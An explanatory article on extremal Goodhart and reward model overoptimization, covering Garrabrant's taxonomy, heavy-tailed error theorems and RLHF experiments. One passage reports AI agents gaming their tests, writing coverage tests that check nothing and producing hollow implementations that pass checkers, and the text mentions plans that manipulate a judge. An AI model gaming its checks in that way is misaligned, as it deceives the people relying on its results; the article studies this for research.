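# Extremal Goodhart: why a good proxy can fail under heavy optimization

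## What is extremal Goodhart?

Extremal Goodhart is one way that optimizing a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) can stop serving the goal. The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary situations, where people have seen the two move together, but stops tracking it in unusual situations where the proxy takes extreme values. Strong optimization leads to those unusual situations. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the effect in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a December 2017 post that divides this general kind of failure into four variants.

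The goal, G, is what somebody really wants, and the proxy, M, is the measure they use in its place. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn, but learning is hard to measure, so it uses their test scores. Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea before Goodhart did (*Building Less Flawed Metrics*, 2020). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased the law in its more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording gives a mechanism for the failure, but Garrabrant's four variants do.

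*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a simple definition of optimization pressure. A system can be in any of many states s, each with a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). The person in charge cannot act on G directly, so they pick a threshold c and permit only states where M(s) is at least c. Raising c applies more optimization pressure.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, so a few terms from that field recur. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains them all at length. Training from human feedback means adjusting a model so that it gives the kind of answers people prefer. A reward model is a second network that learns from a sample of human comparisons to score answers, so that people don't have to judge every one; its score is the proxy M. Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure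 without further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n works like a higher c. KL divergence measures how far the optimized system's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting distribution (zero means the two are identical), and researchers use it to gauge how much optimization has taken place.

### The four variants

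Garrabrant illustrates all four with basketball, where tall people tend to play better.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a proxy also selects for noise, so the result falls short on the goal. A random seven-footer in his twenties, for example, would probably not play basketball as well as the best player of the day, who was only 6 feet 3 inches. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to reach a goal by raising a proxy that does not cause it, such as a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow. In this example, height is the goal and basketball is the proxy. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is so high that the case is no longer an ordinary one. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would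 have struggled to play at all. Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims, who learn what the proxy is and manipulate it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

The seven-footer and Wadlow are both very tall people who disappoint a scout, but for different reasons. Height overstates the seven-footer's ability, yet a scout who knows only height should still choose him over somebody shorter, because the highest proxy value remains the best bet. With Wadlow, the same rule picks a worse player than a moderate preference for height would have picked. Causal Goodhart is different again. Garrabrant points out that it goes away if one looks for cases in which the proxy is already high instead of forcing it up. Extremal Goodhart can result from looking alone, since a search by height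 would still select Wadlow even though nobody made him tall to win games.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer work on how agents reason when they are part of the world they act on, relates regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. A regressional shortfall occurs within the range of experience, so a careful statistician can estimate it in advance and correct for it. An extremal failure occurs outside that range, and weak optimization may give no sign of it. *Embedded Agency* also suggests that as optimization gets stronger, the variants appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This order is a rule of thumb, not based on measurements, but it is a useful warning that someone who has dealt with the early variants may have learned nothing about the later ones.

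### Why extreme cases differ from ordinary ones

In his definition, Garrabrant claims only that worlds where M takes an extreme value *may* be very different from the ordinary worlds where people observed the correlation between M and G. He gives two reasons to expect trouble.

One reason is that "patterns tend to break at simple joints". If a regularity fails somewhere, the boundary can often be described in a few words, such as "M is very large". For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it until the weight gets too large. This is only a heuristic. Many regularities hold far beyond the range where they were first noticed, and this reasoning doesn't let us predict how large M has to be before the pattern fails.

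The other reason is that very high values of M may be so rare that they can go with low values of G without noticeably changing the measured correlation. This reason is better supported because it rests on arithmetic. Suppose a million people have heights and basketball skills that correlate at 0.5. Now add one person who is six standard deviations above the average height and two below the average skill. The correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.49998, a change no study would detect. But a scout who picks the tallest person in the population will almost certainly pick the person we added.

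Garrabrant's example from outside sport is sugar. Humans evolved to like it because it went along with nutrition and survival in an environment that had little of it. They then became very good at obtaining sugar, and now eat enough to damage their health. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a review of such mismatches, similarly says that a strong preference for sweetness led people to energy-dense foods such as ripe fruit when food was scarce, but leads to overconsumption, obesity and diabetes now that refined sugar is everywhere. The biology is less settled than the example suggests. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?*, an article on whether gut microbes influence appetite, accepts that ancestral diets were far lower in simple carbohydrates but denies that the mismatch is enough to explain unhealthy eating. Sugar still works as an illustration,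 because the example only requires a preference that was a good guide at low intake and a bad one at high intake.

A proxy's failure counts as extremal Goodhart only if the proxy fails because its value is extreme, and the value is extreme because somebody was pushing it up. If a proxy stops working because conditions changed while nobody was optimizing anything, that is a different kind of failure.

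### Model insufficiency

Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal Goodhart into two subcases. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is approximately right near the data but omits part of the true relation, because whoever chose it had too few observations to uncover that relation or preferred a simpler measure. The true relation is the same inside and outside the observed range.

A worked example helps here. Let s be the amount of fertilizer on a field and let the goal be the extra crop, G = s - s²/100, in whatever units suit. A farmer who has only tried amounts from 0 to 10 sees something very close to a straight line and adopts the proxy M = s. If the trials are spread evenly over that range, M and G correlate at better than 0.999. (The best-fitting line through zero would have a slope of 0.925 instead of 1, but it ranks every amount in the same order, so the farmer's choices would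 not change.)

| Fertilizer s | Proxy M | Goal G | Error (M - G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | -75 | 225 |

The best amount is 50, five times the most the farmer has tried, so following the proxy beyond the observed range increases the crop at first. Past 50, the proxy keeps rising steadily, but raising M further lowers G. This stage is called overoptimization. At 90 the crop is the same as at 10, at 100 the whole gain is gone, and at 150 the field does much worse than it would have with no fertilizer.

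Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for this subcase is M = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ), but they don't define the prime. The formula makes most sense as shorthand for a tangent line, which adds the value of G at a known point sᵢ to the slope there times the distance from that point, and ignores the curvature. At sᵢ = 0 the fertilizer curve has value 0 and slope 1, so the tangent line is M = s, the farmer's proxy.

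A reward model can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. Selection then favours ever longer answers, eventually reaching lengths at which the extra words add nothing.

### Regime change

In the second subcase, the world works differently beyond some boundary, so even a person who has learned the correct relation for the observed region will be wrong about what happens past that boundary.

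Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples, both about wind. In the first, instruments may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, which changes the relation between measured wind speed and wind damage at the top of the scale. In the second, the relation between height and wind speed itself changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the air, where the ground affects the flow. Even perfect observations from within that layer could fail to reveal what happens above it. In the fertilizer case, by contrast, precise enough measurements would have shown the bend, because G was already 9 instead of 10 at the edge of the data.

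The formula has two pieces: G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a. If x and y are constants, the harm is a one-time drop that further optimization can make up for, which is milder than the surrounding text suggests. Suppose G = M up to 10 and G = M - 15 above it. Pushing M just past 10 drops the goal from 10 to about -5. After that, G rises one for one with M again. G is back to 10 when M reaches 25, and it is 85 when M reaches 100.

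For lasting harm, the slope of G against M has to change. If G = M up to 10 and G = 20 - M above it, there is no sudden drop at the boundary, but every further increase in M lowers G, and at M = 100 G is -80. The paper's wording allows for this, since it describes the relation in the extreme region as one that "may be fundamentally different". The formula does not show it unless y falls as M rises (for example, y = 20 - 2M). This matters for any argument that more optimization must end in disaster, because a regime change alone does not determine whether G rises or falls afterwards.

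Some current usage defines extremal Goodhart by its result rather than its mechanism. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on catching AI agents that game their tests, calls a failure extremal if more optimization past some threshold makes the true objective worse. For example, an agent told to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, writes tests that run every line and check nothing. The paper also classifies as extremal 2,243 recorded agent runs with hollow implementations, meaning code that satisfied the automatic checker to the point of absurdity. This definition is easier to apply because it only requires observing that the true objective got worse. But it would also include causal failures that happen to do damage, and it fits the 15-point shift badly, because optimizing further past the threshold helps in that case.

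### Overfitting and underfitting

The 2017 post and the 2018 paper appear to disagree about machine learning. In the post, Garrabrant writes that many cases of overfitting are a special case of extremal Goodhart. In the paper, he and Manheim stress underfitting, with the example of a modeller who assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. These mistakes are opposites, since an underfitted model is too simple for the pattern in its data and an overfitted one is flexible enough to have learned the noise as well.

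Underfitting and overfitting can both produce this failure, because either can leave a model with errors that are small on the data and large elsewhere. The farmer's straight line underfits because it lacks a term it needs. A second farmer with ten slightly noisy trials could overfit by drawing a ninth-degree polynomial, which has more terms than it should, through every one of them. That curve might shoot upward at s = 12 only because of the noise, and a search for the highest predicted crop would pick the point where the curve is highest. With either model, selecting for the highest prediction favors points where the error makes the prediction too high.

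Another way to see overfitting as a Goodhart effect is to treat the model's score on its training data as the proxy and its score on new data as the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also counts overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. Lambert prefers to distinguish overfitting from overoptimization, because in overfitting both scores measure the same task on different examples, whereas in overoptimization the metric "was never quite right". The distinction is sensible for reward models, since more examples of the same sort may fix overfitting but not overoptimization.

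Overfitting is partly regressional, because choosing the model with the best training score selects partly for luck. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists setting aside some data for testing among the remedies for regressional Goodhart, but this is a weaker remedy for the extremal kind. If the first farmer held back a third of the trials between 0 and 10, M = s would easily pass a test on them, but the test would not cover anything outside that range.

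## When does selecting harder for a proxy start to hurt?

The simplest imperfect proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose that G and the error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, and that M is their sum. Among cases with a given value of M, the average value of G is then

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

where Var stands for variance, the usual measure of spread. With equal variances, expected G is half of M, so a case with M = 4 has a G of 2 on average and a case with M = 10 has a G of 5. The gap between M and G keeps growing, which is regressional Goodhart, but the case with the higher M is always the better bet.

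This doesn't depend on independence. For any jointly normal pair with mean zero, expected G equals M times Cov(G, M)/Var(M), where the covariance Cov is positive if the two tend to rise together. This is a straight line, so a proxy that helps at first helps at every level, and extremal Goodhart cannot occur. If the line slopes down, the proxy does harm from the start, and a sample of ordinary cases would show it. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa present this as an objection to the pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law, because on this model the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed". They then argue that the model is too optimistic.

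### A boundary on what is possible

Garrabrant's counterexample changes the normal pair only by removing every point outside a large circle, which makes some combinations of M and G impossible. With variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, the cut removes about one point in 5,000. The correlation therefore stays near 0.8, and expected G follows the line 0.8M over the ordinary range of M. That line leaves the circle near M = 3.9. Beyond that, the boundary keeps G below the line, and the point with the largest possible M has G = 0.

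| M | G predicted by the line | Largest possible G | Expected G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.58 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| 3.7 | 2.96 | 3.36 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

Expected G peaks near M = 3.7, slightly before the line leaves the circle, because by then the boundary already excludes many of the best cases.

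Someone who draws points at random and keeps the one with the largest M needs roughly 80,000 draws to expect one with M above 3.9, and about 40 trillion to expect one above 4.9. Random sampling would therefore almost never reach the worst region, but an optimizer that could construct high-M points directly might get there quickly.

### Heavy and light tails

Noise can also make a proxy fail without any boundary, if extreme errors are common enough. A random quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, that chance multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, such as one where the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x³, are heavy-tailed.

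When the error is heavy-tailed, harsher selection makes G matter less. Suppose we accept only cases with M of at least 10. A case with G = 2 needs an error of at least 8, and a case with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the error is normal with variance 1, the first case is about 80 million times as likely to qualify. If the error is heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, the first case is only about twice as likely to qualify. When the threshold rises to 100, that advantage shrinks to about 6%, whereas with normal error it grows much larger.

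Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this formally in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of G and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for it. They also assume that G has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these assumptions, as the threshold on M rises without limit, expected G returns to its average without optimization. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

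In the opposite case, the error is independent of G and its tail is so light that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. Expected G then grows without limit, provided G has no upper bound. A light tail alone does not guarantee this growth. Exponential error is light-tailed, but that ratio stays constant, so it falls between the two results. If G is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, a direct calculation shows that expected G levels off at 1.

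In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine the correlation between M and G among only the cases with the highest M. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation goes to zero, so that pushing M further is useless, and strong Goodhart when the correlation is negative, so that pushing M further does harm.

In one clear example of harm, the goal G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy M is G plus an independent power-law error. As the threshold for M rises, the expected G of accepted cases rises at first, then drops sharply, and ends at its starting value of one half. Among accepted cases, the correlation between M and G turns negative because cases with lower G need larger errors to pass, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to exceed the required size. If the error's density falls as 1/x⁴ and the threshold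 is M = 10, accepted cases with G = 1 have an average M of 14.5, while those with G = 0 average 15. The very highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse cases.

Harm can begin early in this setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between M and G, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every proxy. When the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, harm in their example starts only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, M becomes an excellent guide at the extreme.

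They also tried a log-normal error, which they could only study numerically. Expected G seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, although they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers this case because log-normal errors are subexponential. It implies that expected G must eventually return to one half, so any second rise is either temporary or an artefact of the computation.

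### Why a small KL divergence may not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores commonly penalize its KL divergence from the starting model. Training maximizes the model's average score M minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy (a way of choosing outputs) reaches that score within that limit.

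The construction makes the highest-scoring outputs slightly more common. Suppose an ordinary output scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces outputs scoring above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by about 15, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If G is light-tailed, such a small change cannot raise G noticeably, so the extra score is almost all error. This result does not assume that G and the error are independent. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow.

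With light-tailed, independent error the penalty works well. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β). Since M is G plus the error, that factor splits into one part for G and one for the error, and the error's part has no effect on the distribution of G. If G is standard normal, its average under the best policy is 1/β, so loosening the penalty keeps raising it. (The error's tail must be light enough to keep the averages finite.)

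Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by measuring two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments a language model works with), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the written texts. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. The team also searched directly for high-scoring texts and found none extreme enough to produce the easy gains described above.

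This is decent evidence that these two models are light-tailed over the texts they are likely to be given. It is weaker evidence about larger reward models, or about other kinds of reward, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Finally, the search measured the reward M, not the error. A heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out and leave a light-tailed M, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

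### When the error depends on the goal

Light tails are hard to reconcile with earlier experiments on learned reward models, in which strong optimization eventually lowered the score standing in for the true goal. That score should not fall if the error is light-tailed and independent of G. Kwa and colleagues think the error depends on G, perhaps because the outputs that most inflate the proxy score have features people dislike. They allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavier tails than the open ones.

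Independence is a strong assumption. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains, such as smiles, which indicate happiness in ordinary life but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. Replying to another critic, Kwa defended independence as a reasonable toy model because some properties of a plan raise a judge's rating by making the plan better, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise it without improving the plan, and the two sets may be largely unrelated. Independence seems a fair assumption for tone, but it is less plausible for a plan that manipulates the judge, which was the reviewer's other example.

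When the error is independent of G, selecting for a high M also never gives a lower average G than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up to the 2023 post, gives a short proof. For any fixed value of the error, requiring a high M just means requiring a high G, which cannot lower the average of G. Since this holds for every value of the error, it also holds overall. The guarantee no longer applies once the error depends on G, even if the error averages zero at every value of G.

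An example in a footnote by Kwa and colleagues shows how easily the good cases can fail. G is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when G lies between -1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If that error applied everywhere, expected G would be M/5 and would keep rising with M. Removing the error from the extreme values of G stops that rise, even though it makes M more accurate. Almost every case with a very high M now has G between -1 and 1 and a large error, because an error of 20 is far more likely than a G of 20.

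The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected G, but this appears to be a mistake. Within the middle interval, a case with G near 1 needs a slightly smaller error than a case with G near 0, and at high thresholds that small difference means most selected cases have G near 1. Direct calculation gives an expected G of about 0.74 when M must be at least 1, 0.32 at a threshold of 4, 0.77 at 20 and 0.96 at 100, approaching 1. G stays bounded whether the limit is 0 or 1, so the main point still holds. The drop from 0.74 to 0.32 also shows that light-tailed error can cause overoptimization over a range of thresholds when the error depends on the goal.

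El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how badly selection can fail when the error depends on G. In their worst case, G is never positive, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G. But the error's tail gets thicker as G gets worse. Very high values of M then come mostly from terrible cases, and expected G falls without limit as we select for higher M. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also includes a toy simulation of a recommender system whose proxy underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, M and G had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the highest M had a G of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

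In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and sort outcomes mainly by what happens to expected G. This is an improvement because correlation alone can mislead. With normal noise, the correlation among the top cases slowly goes to zero while expected G keeps rising, which they call benign Goodhart. They define weak Goodhart as expected G staying below some level short of its maximum, and strong Goodhart as expected G going to its minimum. "No Goodhart" applies only when the proxy stays correlated with the goal and the goal reaches its maximum. These definitions reclassify some earlier cases. For example, a bounded goal with independent power-law error was strong Goodhart under the 2024 definition but is weak under the new one.

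| Goal | Error | Expected G as selection gets harder | Class (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal with smaller variance, dependent or not | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to 1/2 | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when G is low | Falls to 0, its minimum | Strong |
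| Never positive, no lower limit | Power law, thicker tail when G is low | Falls without limit | Strong |

In the fourth row, which is Majka and El-Mhamdi's own example, a lighter tail does more damage, contrary to the usual advice. For large M, expected G is about 1/M² if the error's density falls as 1/x³, but about 1/M³ if it falls as 1/x⁴. Large errors occur mainly when G is small, and with a lighter tail, G has to be even smaller to produce an error of the same size. To predict the effect of selecting harder, one therefore needs to know how the error relates to the goal as well as how heavy its tail is.

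### Is heavy-tailed noise still regressional?

Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" of the four variants, and would still choose the option with the largest M. This is right when the noise is normal, but it can be wrong past a certain point when the noise is heavy-tailed, even if the noise is independent of G and has the same distribution everywhere, so that there is no change of regime. Regressional Goodhart is still more benign in the sense that independent noise can at worst return G to its starting average, whereas an extremal failure can push G below it. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader argued that "catastrophic" was too strong a word for returning to the starting point. Its authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. They also said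 that they had set out to model regressional Goodhart, and that they thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall.

Ben Pace, in *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, doubts that the line between regressional and extremal Goodhart is sharp. He considers somebody who judges people's reasoning by how often they agree with him. If he overrates people who share his background, the failure is regressional. If he becomes a dictator surrounded by people who dare not disagree, it is extremal. Pace thinks these are the same type of error, with a huge difference in degree. He separates them by whether the situation falls within the normal range of human experience, which he admits is a fact about people and not about the mathematics.

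*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. If players' average ability keeps rising with height, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse afterwards. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already made the definitions clearer, which doesn't really answer the point. The heavy-tail theorems are a better answer because they show that noise alone can make a useful measure useless, or even misleading, among the highest-scoring cases.

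A newer scheme, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classifies the failures by what the person got wrong. It treats extremal Goodhart as a mistake about the function that connects an action to the goal. Regressional Goodhart occurs when an action also affects the measure directly, without going through the goal. A wrong belief about the noise itself, such as assuming that severe accidents are rarer than they are, is a separate "calibration error". Somebody who assumes normal noise when the noise follows a power law has made this kind of error. In practice, that person is in much the same position as the farmer with the straight line, because ordinary data contain little information about the far tail.

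The two kinds are worth distinguishing mainly because they respond to different remedies. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested averaging many independent evaluations to reduce a heavy-tailed error, but doubted that real evaluations are ever independent enough. An average of independent power-law errors still has a power-law tail, but a much smaller one. If each error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, averaging ten of them makes a very large error about a hundredth as likely. But measuring Robert Wadlow's height ten times would not have helped the scout, because the first measurement was already correct.

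## Does it happen when AI systems are trained on learned rewards?

Nobody designs the errors in a learned reward model, so researchers have to run experiments to see what happens when a system optimizes the model heavily. In most of these experiments, performance on the intended goal rises and then falls, though the evidence for the fall is much stronger than the evidence about its cause.

### A reward model in place of the human judge

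Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring G directly would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges. Its score, the gold reward, is G. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the language model to score higher.

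Under both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold reward to zero. These curves then fit the results:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α - βd) | d(α - β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β - 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β - 1) |
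| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength in the previous section. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and it still fit when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

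For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α - 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at n = 32, or 2.5 nats, the gain disappears at 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 answers per prompt. The decline is slow at first, so drawing 320 answers instead of 32 would lose only about 15% of the gain.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 of them, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a difference, but going through the same ones four times did not. When the language model being optimized had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between M and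 G was about the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system exploits a flawed proxy faster, but two model sizes are too few to settle it.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, though it works well within a single method.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 1,000, it was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of -0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person, and the experiment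 can't capture failures caused by the difference between the two.

### What causes the fall?

Gao and colleagues think the β term comes mostly from extremal Goodhart. As optimization proceeds, the answers become unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores stop being a good measure of their quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, much as Gao and colleagues' hypothetical one overvalued length. They think ordinary noise shows up in the α term. M rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the gap between that slope and the smaller α to selecting for noise.

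Their argument that noise did not cause the fall is sound, but only for some kinds of noise. They assume that G is normally distributed and that the error is independent of G and either normal or confined to a narrow range. The fall could therefore come from unfamiliar answers, a heavy-tailed error, or an error that is larger for bad answers.

We can't tell from the shape of the curve which of these three causes is responsible. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n can lower G only if average G falls somewhere as we move up the ranking of answers by proxy score. All three causes can produce such a fall. But in the fitted formula, the best-of-n curve drops below its starting level past d = α/β. Independent noise can't cause that, however heavy its tail, so if the formula holds that far out, the error must depend on G.

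A more direct test would change how familiar the answers are to the reward model and leave everything else alone. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) come close to this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Partway through training, they refit the reward model to the same comparisons, without adding labels or answers, but give more weight to pairs of answers that the current language model is more likely to produce than the original one was. If the reward model's only problem were noisy or scarce labels, reweighting should not help, and it could easily hurt because it makes the estimates less stable. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, reweighting led to better final models than standard training.

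Their explanation is that the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere, so the best fit to the original answers is not the best fit to the new ones. This is model insufficiency, the same problem as with the farmer's straight line. A line fitted to all the trials between 0 and 10 has a slope of 0.9, and one fitted mainly to the trials near 10 has a slope closer to 0.8. The second line predicts better just beyond 10, but it still never turns downward. Reweighting likewise corrects the reward model only where the old answers contain some information about the new ones. The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar answers cause part of the damage, but it doesn't measure how much.

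### Repeating the feedback

If unfamiliar answers are the problem, collecting new comparisons on the current model's answers should help. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict by how much. Suppose training covers the distance d in k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model. One round covers d/k and earns (d/k)(α - β log(d/k)), so k rounds earn

d(α - β log d + β log k)

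Fresh feedback therefore adds βd log k. It doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce the effect of ordinary noise. Each extra round helps less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for very large k.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. After one round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also prevented the collapse. The improvement therefore came partly from which answers were compared,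 not just from the number of comparisons.

The gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This roughly agrees with the predicted diminishing returns, but it isn't a proper test of the formula, because in the most reliable version of the experiment each round restarted from the original language model. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, as the formula assumes, a model that had already overoptimized did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four.

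### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods, most famously direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the human comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4 rated the model's summary above the human-written one.

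The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose limit on the divergence, models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so we can't determine from the data which form is right.

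The cause may be different here. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. A model fits these comparisons as well as possible if it gives the first two answers half the time each, but also if it always gives the third answer, which is in neither comparison. Training can move probability onto answers that aren't in the data, because the model can fit the data equally well that way. This is less clearly extremal Goodhart, because it doesn't require a search for a very high proxy value.

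### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the achievable gain in G grows as the square root of log C or K, whichever is smaller, where C is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed.

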